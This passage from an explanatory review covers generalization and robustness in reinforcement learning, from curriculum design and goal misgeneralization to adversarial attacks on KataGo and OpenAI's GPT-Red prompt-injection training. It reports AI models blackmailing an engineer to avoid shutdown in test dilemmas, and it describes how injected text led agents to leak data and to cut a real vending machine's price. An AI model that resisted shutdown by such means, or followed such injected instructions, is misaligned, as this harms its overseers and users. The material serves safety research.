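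Later comparisons have had different results about which score works best. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) adopted learnability because of the 2024 findings. Monette and colleagues tested their method with several scores. In Minigrid, a set of small mazes where a program can calculate regret exactly, the version that used exact regret was by far the most robust on the levels where it performed worst. In the more varied XLand-Minigrid, their method beat earlier ones only when it used learnability.

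Mead and colleagues found that learnability does poorly when they add a key and a locked door to the mazes. In most random levels the agent can walk around the door, so levels that require the key are rare, and they are also the hardest. They think learnability does poorly here because it uses only the outcome of an episode.

Their own score is based on the point in each episode where the agent is most likely to succeed. Suppose an agent reaches the goal 30% of the time from the start, but 80% of the time once it holds the key. If the maze has no randomness, the best policy can always fetch the key, so it succeeds at least 80% of the time and the agent's regret is at least 0.5. The program can only estimate these percentages, and an overestimate can make an impossible level look valuable. They therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved, which also excludes solvable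 levels that are still too hard for it.

They combined this score with a generator that builds each level while the agent explores it, so that the generator learns which part of the level caused trouble. On levels with the key and door, this method did better than replay and editing on grids of 13 by 13 cells. Its lead grew at 17 by 17 and 21 by 21, where random generation seldom produces a useful level. Training took about four times as long, though, and the final results were similar on small mazes without a key.

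Learnability also has a more basic limitation for designers who care about the worst case. A level the agent solves 2% of the time gets the same score as one it solves 98% of the time, although the regret on the first is 49 times as large if success earns 1 and is always attainable. The score identifies levels from which the agent can learn quickly, but choosing levels by it gives no minimax guarantee.

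### Environments for language-model agents

The same choice arises for language models that learn to work as agents. Developers often have the model attempt each task several times and reinforce the better attempts. If all attempts succeed or all fail, none is better than the others. With eight attempts, this happens 66% of the time on a task the model solves 5% of the time, but less than 1% of the time on a task it solves half the time.

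Most methods therefore aim at intermediate difficulty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a preference for tasks that a model solves roughly 30–70% of the time, where learnability is at least 84% of its maximum. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) covers two systems that adjust difficulty during training. RLVE adds harder problems once the success rate on the current hardest ones passes a threshold, and SCALER keeps the success rate near a target range.

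*Environment Evolution for Terminal Agents* (Fan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) edits whole environments for agents that operate a computer by typing commands. Starting from 500 tasks, a group of language-model agents makes each task harder over 15 generations by adding steps, changing the situation or requiring a rarer skill. For every new version, a reference solution must succeed, an empty solution must fail, and a reviewer must find no quality problems. The reference solution shows that the task is solvable, whereas in PAIRED the only evidence of this is the antagonist's success.

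The edits do not depend on the weaknesses of the model being trained. Fan and colleagues argue that methods which build tasks around a model's failures find only the weaknesses that their starting tasks expose, and run out of failures to build on as these become rare. The model's success rate still determines when training moves to the next version, which happens only after the model succeeds in at least seven of eight attempts.

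They trained two open-weight models for 200 steps and compared this method with one that builds tasks around the model's failures and one that merges several difficult tasks into one. These are the best scores that each method reached on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line tasks kept out of training:

| Training environments | Qwen3.6-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| Edited over generations | 71.5% | 64.9% |
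| Built around the model's failures | 62.9% | 55.1% |
| Merged from difficult tasks | 60.0% | 52.8% |

The gains over the starting models were 14.4 and 18.0 percentage points. The Terminal-Bench score is an average over its tasks, so these gains could have come entirely from tasks of moderate difficulty. Fan and colleagues did not separately measure success on each model's worst tasks, which Rutherford and colleagues did for navigation.

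## Why does an agent that did well in training fail in a new environment?

An agent can score well in its training environments and badly in new ones because it practiced in too few environments, because it could not tell from its experience how new environments work, or because it learned to pursue something other than the intended goal. These causes need different remedies. For example, training in more environments of the same kind makes up for a lack of practice, but it may not help an agent that learned the wrong goal.

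### Too few levels

In the 2010s, researchers usually tested game-playing agents on the same levels they had trained them on, so the tests didn't show how the agents would do on levels they hadn't practiced. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues measured this in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) using CoinRun, a simple platform game. The character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, the only reward. A program generates the levels, so the researchers could train agents on different numbers of levels and test them on new ones from the same program.

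| Training levels | Success on training levels | Success on new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 2,000 | 97.8% | 90.9% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

Agents with 100 training levels failed about 55 times as often on new levels as on familiar ones.

Bounds based on distances between distributions could not have predicted these results. The program can generate about four billion levels, so nearly every test level lies outside the training set, whether that set has 100 levels or 16,000. In both cases the total variation distance is almost 1 and the KL divergence is infinite. The agents trained on 16,000 levels did well because what they had learned also worked on unseen levels, which depends on the learner as well as on the two distributions.

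The number of training levels an agent needs also varies with the network and the task. A smaller network solved only 87.6% of new CoinRun levels after training on 16,000. In a game of random mazes, agents trained on 1,000 levels solved 92% of those levels and 68% of new ones. The gap closed only at about 128,000 training levels.

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) extended the experiment to Procgen, a collection of CoinRun and 15 other games. Agents needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap. In many of the games, training on more levels eventually raised the score on the *training* levels too, which the researchers attribute to easy levels preparing the agent for hard ones. They also trained agents on levels in a fixed order, roughly as in the Atari games that were then the standard benchmark. These agents became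 competent at the first several levels but learned almost nothing about the game in general, as the researchers found when they randomized the order.

These agents learned from scratch, using small networks that saw only the pixels on the screen. Their results show that an agent can score well in training and still fail in a new environment, but the number of levels they needed doesn't indicate what a language-model agent needs today.

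### What a finite training set leaves uncertain

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme et al., 2021) argues that the best policy for the training environments can be a poor one for new environments, even when both come from the same distribution. Its example is a robot that feeds the otters in a zoo. The robot can find them by peeking through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or by reading a hand-drawn map. With enough practice, it reads the maps of its training zoos perfectly, so ordinary training favors the map. But it may misread the unfamiliar maps of new zoos, and if it reads only 80% of them correctly, it would do better to peek.

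The new map does show where the otters are, but for a robot that can't read it, their location might as well be hidden. Theorists call a problem in which the agent cannot observe everything relevant a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Ghosh and colleagues call this one an *epistemic* POMDP, because what is hidden depends on what the agent has had a chance to learn. Each episode takes place in an environment $M$, drawn according to how probable it is given the training data, and the agent does not observe which one it is in. The quantity to maximize is

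$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{M\sim P(M\mid\text{data})}\left[J_M(\pi)\right],$$

where $J_M(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ in environment $M$. If the probabilities assigned before training were correct, $J(\pi)$ equals the policy's expected return at test time. This is an average over possible environments, whereas a robust Markov decision process uses the worst one.

The best policy for an epistemic POMDP often has to learn from its mistakes during an episode. Suppose an agent guesses which garment a photograph shows until it is right or has made 100 guesses, and loses a point for each wrong guess. Based on the agent's training data, a new photograph is 70% likely to show a shirt and 30% likely to show a coat. An agent that always guesses "shirt" loses 30 points on average, because 30% of the time it is wrong 100 times in a row. An agent that starts with "shirt" and switches to "coat"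 after a mistake loses an average of 0.3 points. An agent without memory does best by guessing at random, choosing "shirt" about 60% of the time, and loses about 0.9 points on average.

When Ghosh and colleagues ran such a game with photographs of clothing, a standard algorithm learned to repeat the same wrong answer. Two variants that changed their guess after a mistake did better on new photographs, although all three did equally well in training. Adding a fixed amount of randomness is not a general solution, because an agent should act at random only where it is unsure, and in a familiar maze it should walk straight to the exit.

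Their practical method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping random samples of the training levels and penalizes each for departing from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favors. In tests on four Procgen games with 200 training levels each, LEEP scored higher on new levels than ordinary training in three games and about the same in the fourth. With only 50 levels of the maze game, ordinary training left the agent worse at new mazes than the random policy it had started from, and LEEP avoided this. The researchers acknowledge that four policies only crudely approximate the full set of environments that fit the data.

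With unlimited training zoos, the robot would eventually learn to read any map, so adding training levels reduces this problem too. The epistemic POMDP matters when designers can't get more levels and have to decide how the agent should act given what it doesn't know.

### Robust skills with the wrong goal

An agent can also remain competent in a new environment but pursue the wrong objective. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, therefore proposes describing robustness on two scales, one for an agent's capabilities and one for how well its objective matches the intended one. On this view, more robust capabilities are not always better, because an agent with the wrong objective may do less harm if a new situation confuses it than if it stays competent. A competent agent might, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. Mikulik presents this as an intuitive picture and notes that neither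 scale has an obvious measure.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced such failures in modified Procgen games. They trained CoinRun agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, using 100,000 levels, far more than the 16,000 that had closed the gap in 2018. Then they moved the coin to random places. In all ten training runs, the agents still got through the obstacles to the end of the level but generally ran past the coin.

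The 2018 experiments could not have revealed this failure, because the coin was at the far right of every test level too. On such levels, an agent that heads for the coin earns the same reward as one that heads right, so neither the training reward nor the test reward can distinguish them. Langosco and colleagues expect an agent to learn the unintended goal when that goal is easier to learn than the intended one or gives more frequent feedback.

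To see what the agents were pursuing, the researchers made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. The critic, a second network that estimates future reward and guides the agent's training, gave the highest values to positions just before the wall. The presence of a coin made no discernible difference to its estimates. The two networks had therefore learned different substitutes for the intended goal.

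In the keys-and-chests game, the agent earns a reward for each chest it opens, and opening a chest uses up a key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. On test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although they could use only half of them. They earned far less reward than in training. In another experiment, agents trained to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. They chose the gem 89% of the time, though they had no evidence from training about whether color or shape mattered.

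Varying a few training levels can help a lot. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, CoinRun agents missed it much less often, and a larger share helped more. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere. But in a maze game where the reward was a piece of cheese in the upper right corner, agents kept heading for the corner until the cheese could appear across quite a large area. Enough variation for one game may therefore be too little for another.

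Nobody can observe an agent's goal directly, so Langosco and colleagues define goal misgeneralization by behavior. They compare the probability of the agent's path $\tau$ if it was pursuing one of many possible goals, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$, with the probability of that path if it was following a fixed rule without a goal, $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$. An agent has the wrong goal if its test reward is low and $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)>p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ on average. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 0.9999 that agents heading for the wrong place were pursuing a goal, and 0.07 for agents that wandered at random after losing their way. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

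### Minimax regret as a remedy

If a few unusual levels can correct an agent's goal, designers need to find them without knowing which wrong goal the agent might learn. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes searching for levels with high regret. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret on levels where the cheese is not in the corner, so an adversary that maximizes regret should pick those levels.

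The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if pursuing the wrong goal there can lower the agent's return by more than some amount $C$, where returns are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. On the other levels, any policy that is best for the wrong goal is also best for the right one. Distinguishing levels make up a small share $\alpha$ of the training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of the levels the agent meets in use.

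Its first theorem concerns training for the highest average return. No training run is perfect, so suppose it finds a policy whose average return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, that policy may pursue the wrong goal perfectly and lose more than $\beta C$ in use. For example, if the cheese is outside the corner on 1% of training levels, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in training. If $C=0.5$ and the cheese is outside the corner on every level in use, the mouse loses more than 0.5. The theorem shows that training can end this way, but not that it will.

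According to the second theorem, a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum gets within $\varepsilon$ of the best average return under *every* distribution of levels in the design space. If the agent can observe the whole level, some policy acts optimally on every level, so the minimum worst-case regret is zero. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ on each level, and hence on average over any distribution of levels. If parts of the level are hidden, the bound has to allow for the regret that no policy can avoid.

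The experiments used three grid worlds: a maze with cheese usually in the corner, a world with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. Agents trained with domain randomization needed a share of about 10% to learn the right goal in the corner and keys-and-chests worlds, and about 1% in the dish world. Regret-based replay and editing generally worked with smaller shares. In the corner world, every regret-based method produced the right behavior at 1%. When a program supplied the exact best return for each level, the level-editing method ACCEL produced the right behavior in all three worlds at every share above zero.

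When ACCEL had to estimate the best return from the agent's own results, it did worse than domain randomization at keys and chests. On levels with few chests, agents rarely get a high return by chance, so the estimated best return is too low and the levels that would correct the agent appear to have little regret. Replay also can't find distinguishing levels that never occur in training. ACCEL could still prevent the failure in that case, but only if its random edits could create such levels.

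The method also assumes that the reward is correct on distinguishing levels. Designers may not have specified the right reward for a situation they never thought about, and a regret-maximizing adversary would then train the agent to do the wrong thing there.

### Language-model agents in new environments

A language model learns about many environments from text before it is trained as an agent, so it has more knowledge to apply in a new environment than a network that learned one game from pixels. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) distinguishes testing an agent on new tasks in its training environment from testing it in environments whose states, actions and dynamics may be quite different. Results on the first test can be a poor guide to results on the second.

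*Policy and World Modeling Co-Training for Language Agents* (2026) gives an example with a small model of 1.5 billion parameters. After reinforcement learning on ALFWorld, a set of text-based household tasks, the model completed 66.7% of tasks in unseen ALFWorld environments but only 5.7% on WebShop, a simulated online store. When the researchers also trained it to predict how the environment would respond to its actions, the success rates rose to 76.3% and 10.8%. Its WebShop score, a separate measure, rose from 13.2 to 44.8, so the extra training helped more than the success rate alone suggests.

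*Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found a similar pattern in agents trained in one environment at a time and tested in others. Training improved most agents' performance in unfamiliar environments, but they still did much worse there than in their training environment, and a few agents did worse than before training. How much of the improvement carried over depended heavily on the test environment.

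Training in several environments seems to help. *LatentGym* (2026) gives agents sequences of tasks that share a hidden property, so an agent can use what it discovers in one task to do the next. This resembles the epistemic POMDP, where the agent also has to work out which environment it is in while it is being used. When only the hidden property was new, trained agents collected an average of 55% more reward than the original model. When the whole environment was new, agents trained in the other environments still beat the original model in all four cases, by an average of 14%.

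A new environment may also be a new combination of familiar ones. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained agents on tasks that span several environments and require up to 14 tool calls. At all three model sizes, training also raised the success rate on combinations of environments that had not appeared in training. The agents tended to improve on longer tasks too, whose reference solutions took 16 to 28 calls, though the gains varied with model size.

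*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) reports unusually broad transfer in a model that predicts how environments respond, rather than one that acts in them. Reinforcement learning on command-line data alone raised the model's command-line score by 14.2 points. It also raised the scores on software engineering and web search, which were not in that training data, by 11.5 and 11.8 points. The paper concludes that the training reinforced general knowledge of how environments behave. Since the gains appeared within the first ten training steps, the training may instead have mostly brought out knowledge the model already had.

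Most of these studies measure improvement over the untrained model. An agent can improve in every new environment and still be unreliable in all of them, as the WebShop result shows.

### Alignment training in new situations

Developers also train language models to behave ethically, and this training has to carry over to situations that nobody anticipated. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied this at Anthropic, mainly with the older models Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Their tests placed a model in fictional dilemmas where it could reach its goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

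They think the original misbehavior came mainly from a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, but in the tests the model acted on its own through tools. They suggest that in such unfamiliar situations, the model fell back on how AIs behave in the text it first learned from, including science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

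The researchers first trained the model on dilemmas much like those in the tests. They later tried training on conversations in which a *user* faced a dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved in the tests after each kind of training.

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
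| Similar dilemmas, model also discusses its ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The advice data worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size about dilemmas like those in the tests. The quality of the advice data also mattered. Misbehavior rose to 19% when the researchers skipped a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave.

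In a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice misbehaved least overall, while training on dilemmas similar to the tests brought no such improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic trained on such dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from that training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. Kutasov and colleagues therefore consider training on the test distribution risky, because it lowers the measured rate and makes misbehavior harder to detect without making the model much safer in general.

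Other training material that looked nothing like the tests helped too. Documents about the constitution, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and in further experiments the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety conversations also made the model improve faster, although it never needed the tools.

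Kutasov and colleagues caution that they tested a limited set of scenarios and cannot rule out harmful behavior in others. They also leave open whether their methods will keep working as models become more capable.

In any alignment training, the same examples of good behavior can fit several sets of values, just as running to the right fitted two goals in CoinRun. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the models' intended values before the usual alignment training. Two models that then received identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which documents they had been trained on first.

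## Does training against an attacker make an agent robust?

An opponent can seek out situations an agent handles badly, including ones that would almost never arise by chance. Designers of game-playing programs have long prepared agents for opponents through self-play, in which an agent learns by playing copies of itself. In two-player zero-sum games, an idealized form of self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium, whose strategies no opponent can exploit. Real training runs fall short of this ideal, and researchers have trained opponents that reliably beat very strong self-play agents without being good at the game themselves.

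### Why self-play leaves gaps

In self-play, an agent plays only against copies of itself. If neither copy steers the game toward a certain kind of position, the agent gets almost no practice with it. An outside opponent can steer toward that kind of position in every game. This is a support shift, as with the delivery robot that never fell in training.

Results against ordinary opponents do not reveal such gaps, because in many games A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. In *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026), agents for a digital card game that were closely matched against each other were 28 points apart when each faced a learner trained specifically to beat it. The size of that gap is uncertain because each agent faced only one such learner.

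Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Policies*, trained opponents of this kind for simulated robots that compete in contests such as a soccer penalty shoot-out. The robots under attack had trained for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps against randomly chosen old versions of their opponents. The attackers learned to beat them even though they could affect them only by moving their own bodies in the shared environment. But the robots under attack performed below human level, so limited skill might explain why they lost.

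Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) tested that explanation in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, using KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo chooses each move using a neural network and a search through possible continuations. Each position it examines in the search is a "visit", and with 4,096 visits per move KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

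The attackers trained against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from their own moves. They could run KataGo's network on any position to predict its replies, but they could not see its weights. The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo without search, by getting it to end the game too early. Training this attacker took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. A simple rule about when KataGo may pass stopped this attack, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 games.

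The researchers then trained a second attacker against the patched program, and it learned a different strategy. This "cyclic" attacker gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's network typically predicts a win with over 99% confidence for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Training it took 2,223 GPU-days, an estimated 14% or so of the compute used to train KataGo.

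Amateur players beat the cyclic attacker easily, so it was beating KataGo by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by being better at Go overall. A Go expert on the team learned the strategy from the attacker's game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

### Three defenses for KataGo

Go should be an easy place to build a robust agent because the best programs play far better than people, an attacker has only a limited set of legal moves, and the cyclic attack is simple enough that a novice can learn to defend against it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses and trained new attackers against each.

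In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting some of its self-play games from positions typical of the cyclic attack, at first 0.08% of games and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attacker's win rate eventually fell to 0%. Tseng and colleagues then trained that attacker further against the defended program, using 8% of the compute that had gone into the defense. Its win rate rose back to 92% with only a slight variant of its old strategy. They also found an unrelated weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. An attacker that exploits this weakness won 91% of games at 512 visits.

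In February 2024, the developers added positions from both new attackers to the training data. By May, the new cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%, and the attacker that relied on the giveaway won none of 200 games. The researchers then trained an older cyclic attacker for another 293 GPU-days, after which it won 75% of games against the May version.

**Repeated rounds of attack and defense.** The researchers began with the undefended KataGo and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest against itself, until its win rate stopped rising. Then the attacker trained against a frozen copy of the improved KataGo. After nine rounds, KataGo beat all the attackers it had trained against, losing only an occasional game.

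The last attacker in the series, which KataGo had not trained against, beat the final version 90% of the time and was trained with 26% of KataGo's total training compute. The researchers also trained a separate attacker without access to the intermediate versions, which an outsider would also lack. It won 81% of games at 512 visits after training with less than 5% of KataGo's compute. Both attackers again used rings of stones. The variants in all nine rounds look much alike to human players, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others, but KataGo had to learn them more or less one at a time.

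The nine rounds also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the undefended version won 66% of games against the defended one.

KataGo's convolutional network builds up its evaluation of the board from small neighborhoods of points. Its lead developer had suggested that this might make large rings hard to recognize. The researchers therefore trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. With 32,768 visits, the program reached about the level of top human players.

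The original attacker had never played this program and still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. A version trained further against it won 78% at 65,536 visits, so replacing the convolutional design does not remove the weakness. The attacker's total compute was more than four times the new program's, so the experiment does not show that the attack takes little compute. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since an agent that plays only its equal may settle on a way of judging stones that fails for rings.

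The table gives the share of games that each new attacker won, where the paper's summary of results reports one. An attacker's compute includes that of any earlier attacker it started from. (The figure for the original attacker is 10% instead of 14% because Tseng and colleagues revised the estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

| KataGo version | Attacker | Compute, as a share of the defender's | 512 visits | 4,096 visits | 65,536 visits |
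|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended, 2022 | Original cyclic | 10% | – | 97% | – |
| Known positions, December 2023 | Two-stone giveaway | 6% | 91% | – | – |
| Known positions, December 2023 | New cyclic | 13% | – | 65% | 27% |
| Known positions, May 2024 | New cyclic | 9% | – | 75% | 56% |
| Nine rounds | Last in the series | 26% | – | 59% | 42% |
| Nine rounds | First outside attacker | 5% | 81% | 4% | – |
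| Nine rounds | Second outside attacker | 9% | 91% | 5% | – |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 467% | – | – | 78% |

### How much search helps the defender

Win rates against the defender fell whenever it searched more, so the figures of 92% and 90% hold only for limited search. The network evaluates a position without looking ahead, and search checks that evaluation by playing out continuations. If the network also misjudges the ring in those continuations, the search detects the danger only when it reaches the capture. With more visits, the search goes further ahead and is more likely to find the capture while the defender can still avoid it.

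How much more search helps depends on the attack. Against the undefended KataGo, Wang and colleagues' attacker still won 82% of games at one million visits and 72% at ten million, which takes over an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. But the two outside attackers in the table almost stopped winning as visits rose from 512 to 4,096. The win rate of the last attacker in the series fell much more slowly.

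Tseng and colleagues compared these declines with the benefit KataGo gets from extra search when it plays a copy of itself whose search stays fixed. Overcoming the strongest attackers took more additional search than overcoming the copy. By that standard, none of the defended programs uses extra search well against the strongest attackers.

The results for the nine-round defense also show that a failed attack can make a program look more robust than it is. If the researchers had trained only the two outside attackers, they would have seen win rates of 4% and 5% at 4,096 visits and might have called the program robust at that setting. The last attacker in the series won 59% of its games. Three of the earlier attackers in that series also did badly against the versions they trained on, but the last attacker beat all of those versions.

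Progress in training an attacker is hard to predict. The original cyclic attacker made little progress for several hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. An attacker's win rate may stop rising because no attacker could do better, or because the run has settled on a poor strategy.

### Later work on Go

In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They estimate that the original attacker has a 24% chance of success against it, compared with 70% against a purely convolutional network trained on the same human games. Their test used 24 recorded games by that attacker. Recorded moves cannot adjust to a new network, so the result shows that the network is better at recognizing a known pattern, but not how it would do against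 an attacker trained against it.

KataGo's developers introduced a larger network in May 2024 and a stronger one in April 2026. Tseng and colleagues' figures are for older and smaller networks, so they don't show how exploitable the current ones are. In their update log, the developers track playing strength, not resistance to attack. Playing strength is a poor guide to exploitability, since the 2022 version was already strong but still exploitable.

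The May 2024 version is the clearest example of why testing an agent only against attackers from its training data can be misleading. It lost 3% of games to the cyclic attacker from its training data, but a newly trained attacker with the same general strategy won 75%.

### Attackers that spoil the task

In Go, an attacker can succeed only by winning the game. Most agents' tasks are not contests, so an attacker can succeed by making the task impossible, like the adversary that always chose the locked building. Lauffer, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient*, study this problem in cooperative tasks, where two agents share one reward. Self-play prepares an agent especially poorly for these tasks, because each copy of the agent avoids the other's weaknesses instead of exposing them. Training against an attacker can fail too, because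 the attacker can refuse to cooperate, which teaches the agent nothing.

They therefore restrict the attacker to policies that would be best for it with at least one possible partner. Suppose two robots have to pass each other in a corridor, and the agent always keeps right. The attacker is allowed to keep to the side that causes a collision, since that side would be correct with some other partner, but not to stop in the middle, which is bad with every partner. An attacker that keeps to one side can teach the agent to watch which side its partner takes. In several cooperative games, agents trained with this restriction coped better with unfamiliar partners than agents trained with earlier methods.

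### Training language models against prompt injection

Prompt injection attacks hide hostile instructions in text that a language-model agent reads, such as emails or web pages, to make the agent follow them instead of its user's instructions. Developers have trained models to resist these attacks using collections of examples written by people or by other models. According to *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), these collections are small enough that a model quickly learns their particular patterns and stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt.

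Their remedy at OpenAI was to train an attacker and a population of defenders together. Each cycle of training goes roughly as follows:

1. The program picks a task, such as a web search or a coding job, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks a place where an outsider could plausibly write, such as a single search result, and gives the attacker a goal, for example to make the defender leak simulated private data.
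3. The attacker tries out drafts on the defender, revises them and submits a final version.
4. Automatic checks reject any attack that breaks the rules, and the attacker then gets no reward.
5. The defender encounters the final version in the middle of its task. The attacker earns a reward if it achieves its goal, and the defender earns one for resisting and completing the original task.
6. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

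The checks in the fourth step stop the attacker from winning by changing things that no real outsider could change. Similarly, rewarding the defender for finishing its task keeps it from becoming perfectly robust by refusing to do anything.

In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. A mixed population of defenders encouraged it to look for each one's weaknesses. When the researchers trained an attacker against nine fixed defenders, the attacks it found for one defender did not always work on the others.

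The researchers also tested whether the attacker needs to learn. In a smaller experiment, they trained defenders against three kinds of attacker: a fixed language model prompted to attack, a similar fixed model that could also test its drafts on the defender, and an attacker that learned alongside the defender. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest on held-out tests and ended up the most robust. When the researchers trained only the attacker and kept the defender fixed, the resulting attackers did well against that defender but worse against others.

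OpenAI then ran the method with about as much compute as it uses for the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. The resulting attacker, GPT-Red, started from GPT-5.5 and trained against defenders up to and including GPT-5.5. Wallace and colleagues tested it on scenarios from a 2025 competition in which people had tried to hijack agents. It found working attacks in far more of the scenarios than the human contestants had. They also tested it on an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practicing in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals on the real system, including cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents.

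### What the GPT-5.6 results cover

The next production model, GPT-5.6, trained on attacks that GPT-Red generated. Wallace and colleagues report these results:

| Test | Result for GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|
| Recorded human attacks from the 2025 competition | Resisted all of them |
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and kinds of task kept out of training | Resisted more than 50% in every test set and up to 89% |
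| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | Fewer than 4% succeeded |
| The hardest category of attacks sent directly in the chat | Resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

The recorded attacks are the easiest test because people wrote them against earlier models, and the attacks don't adapt to anything GPT-5.6 does differently. A perfect score on them is similar to KataGo's record against its original attacker.

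The second row is a much better test, though still a test with fixed attacks. The researchers ranked GPT-Red's attacks by how often they worked, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also kept one dataset from each broad type of task out of training, along with the entire domain of agentic coding. GPT-5.6 had seen none of this material, so its success must come from something more general than memorized examples. In the hardest sets, however, close to half of the attacks may still have worked. (Errors in labeling and scoring account for some of the apparent failures.)

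The 4% figure is an average over attempts by a live attacker that could try drafts on GPT-5.6 and revise them. If each attempt had an independent 4% chance of success, an attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 17 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because some scenarios are harder than others and a clever attacker learns from failure. On the other hand, the test left out the protections that OpenAI builds around the model, and real attackers usually have less access than GPT-Red, which in training sometimes saw a record of everything the defender had done in response to a draft.

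GPT-Red had never trained against the finished GPT-5.6. It could revise its drafts but could not update its weights. In Go, new training raised attackers' win rates from near 0% to 75% or more.

The same could happen with language models. Every OpenAI production model since GPT-5.2 had trained on attacks from GPT-Red's predecessors, yet GPT-Red still reliably found attacks that worked on all of them, up to GPT-5.5. So the low figure for GPT-5.6 measures its resistance to GPT-Red, and the next attacker in the series may do better. Wallace and colleagues hope that each more robust model will help train a stronger attacker, and they describe robustness as "far from solved". They also say that GPT-Red has had less training with images, attacks spread over several messages, and attempts to extract forbidden content.

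All these results depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. GPT-Red could change one tool result or a few unprotected files. *When Actions Disappear* (Kujur, 2026) considers an attacker that removes some of an agent's legal actions before it chooses. In the largest poker game tested, a self-play agent normally lost 0.09 per hand. It lost 0.63 when actions were removed at random and 3.00 when a trained attacker chose which ones to remove. Part of that gap may come from how many situations each method affected, but in a smaller game the trained attacker did about twice as much damage as random removal even when both affected the same number. Further training under the attack didn't restore the agent's results, which is unsurprising because no policy can use an action that has been removed. For a software agent, the equivalent would be an attacker who can disable its tools.

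### What a more expensive attack is worth

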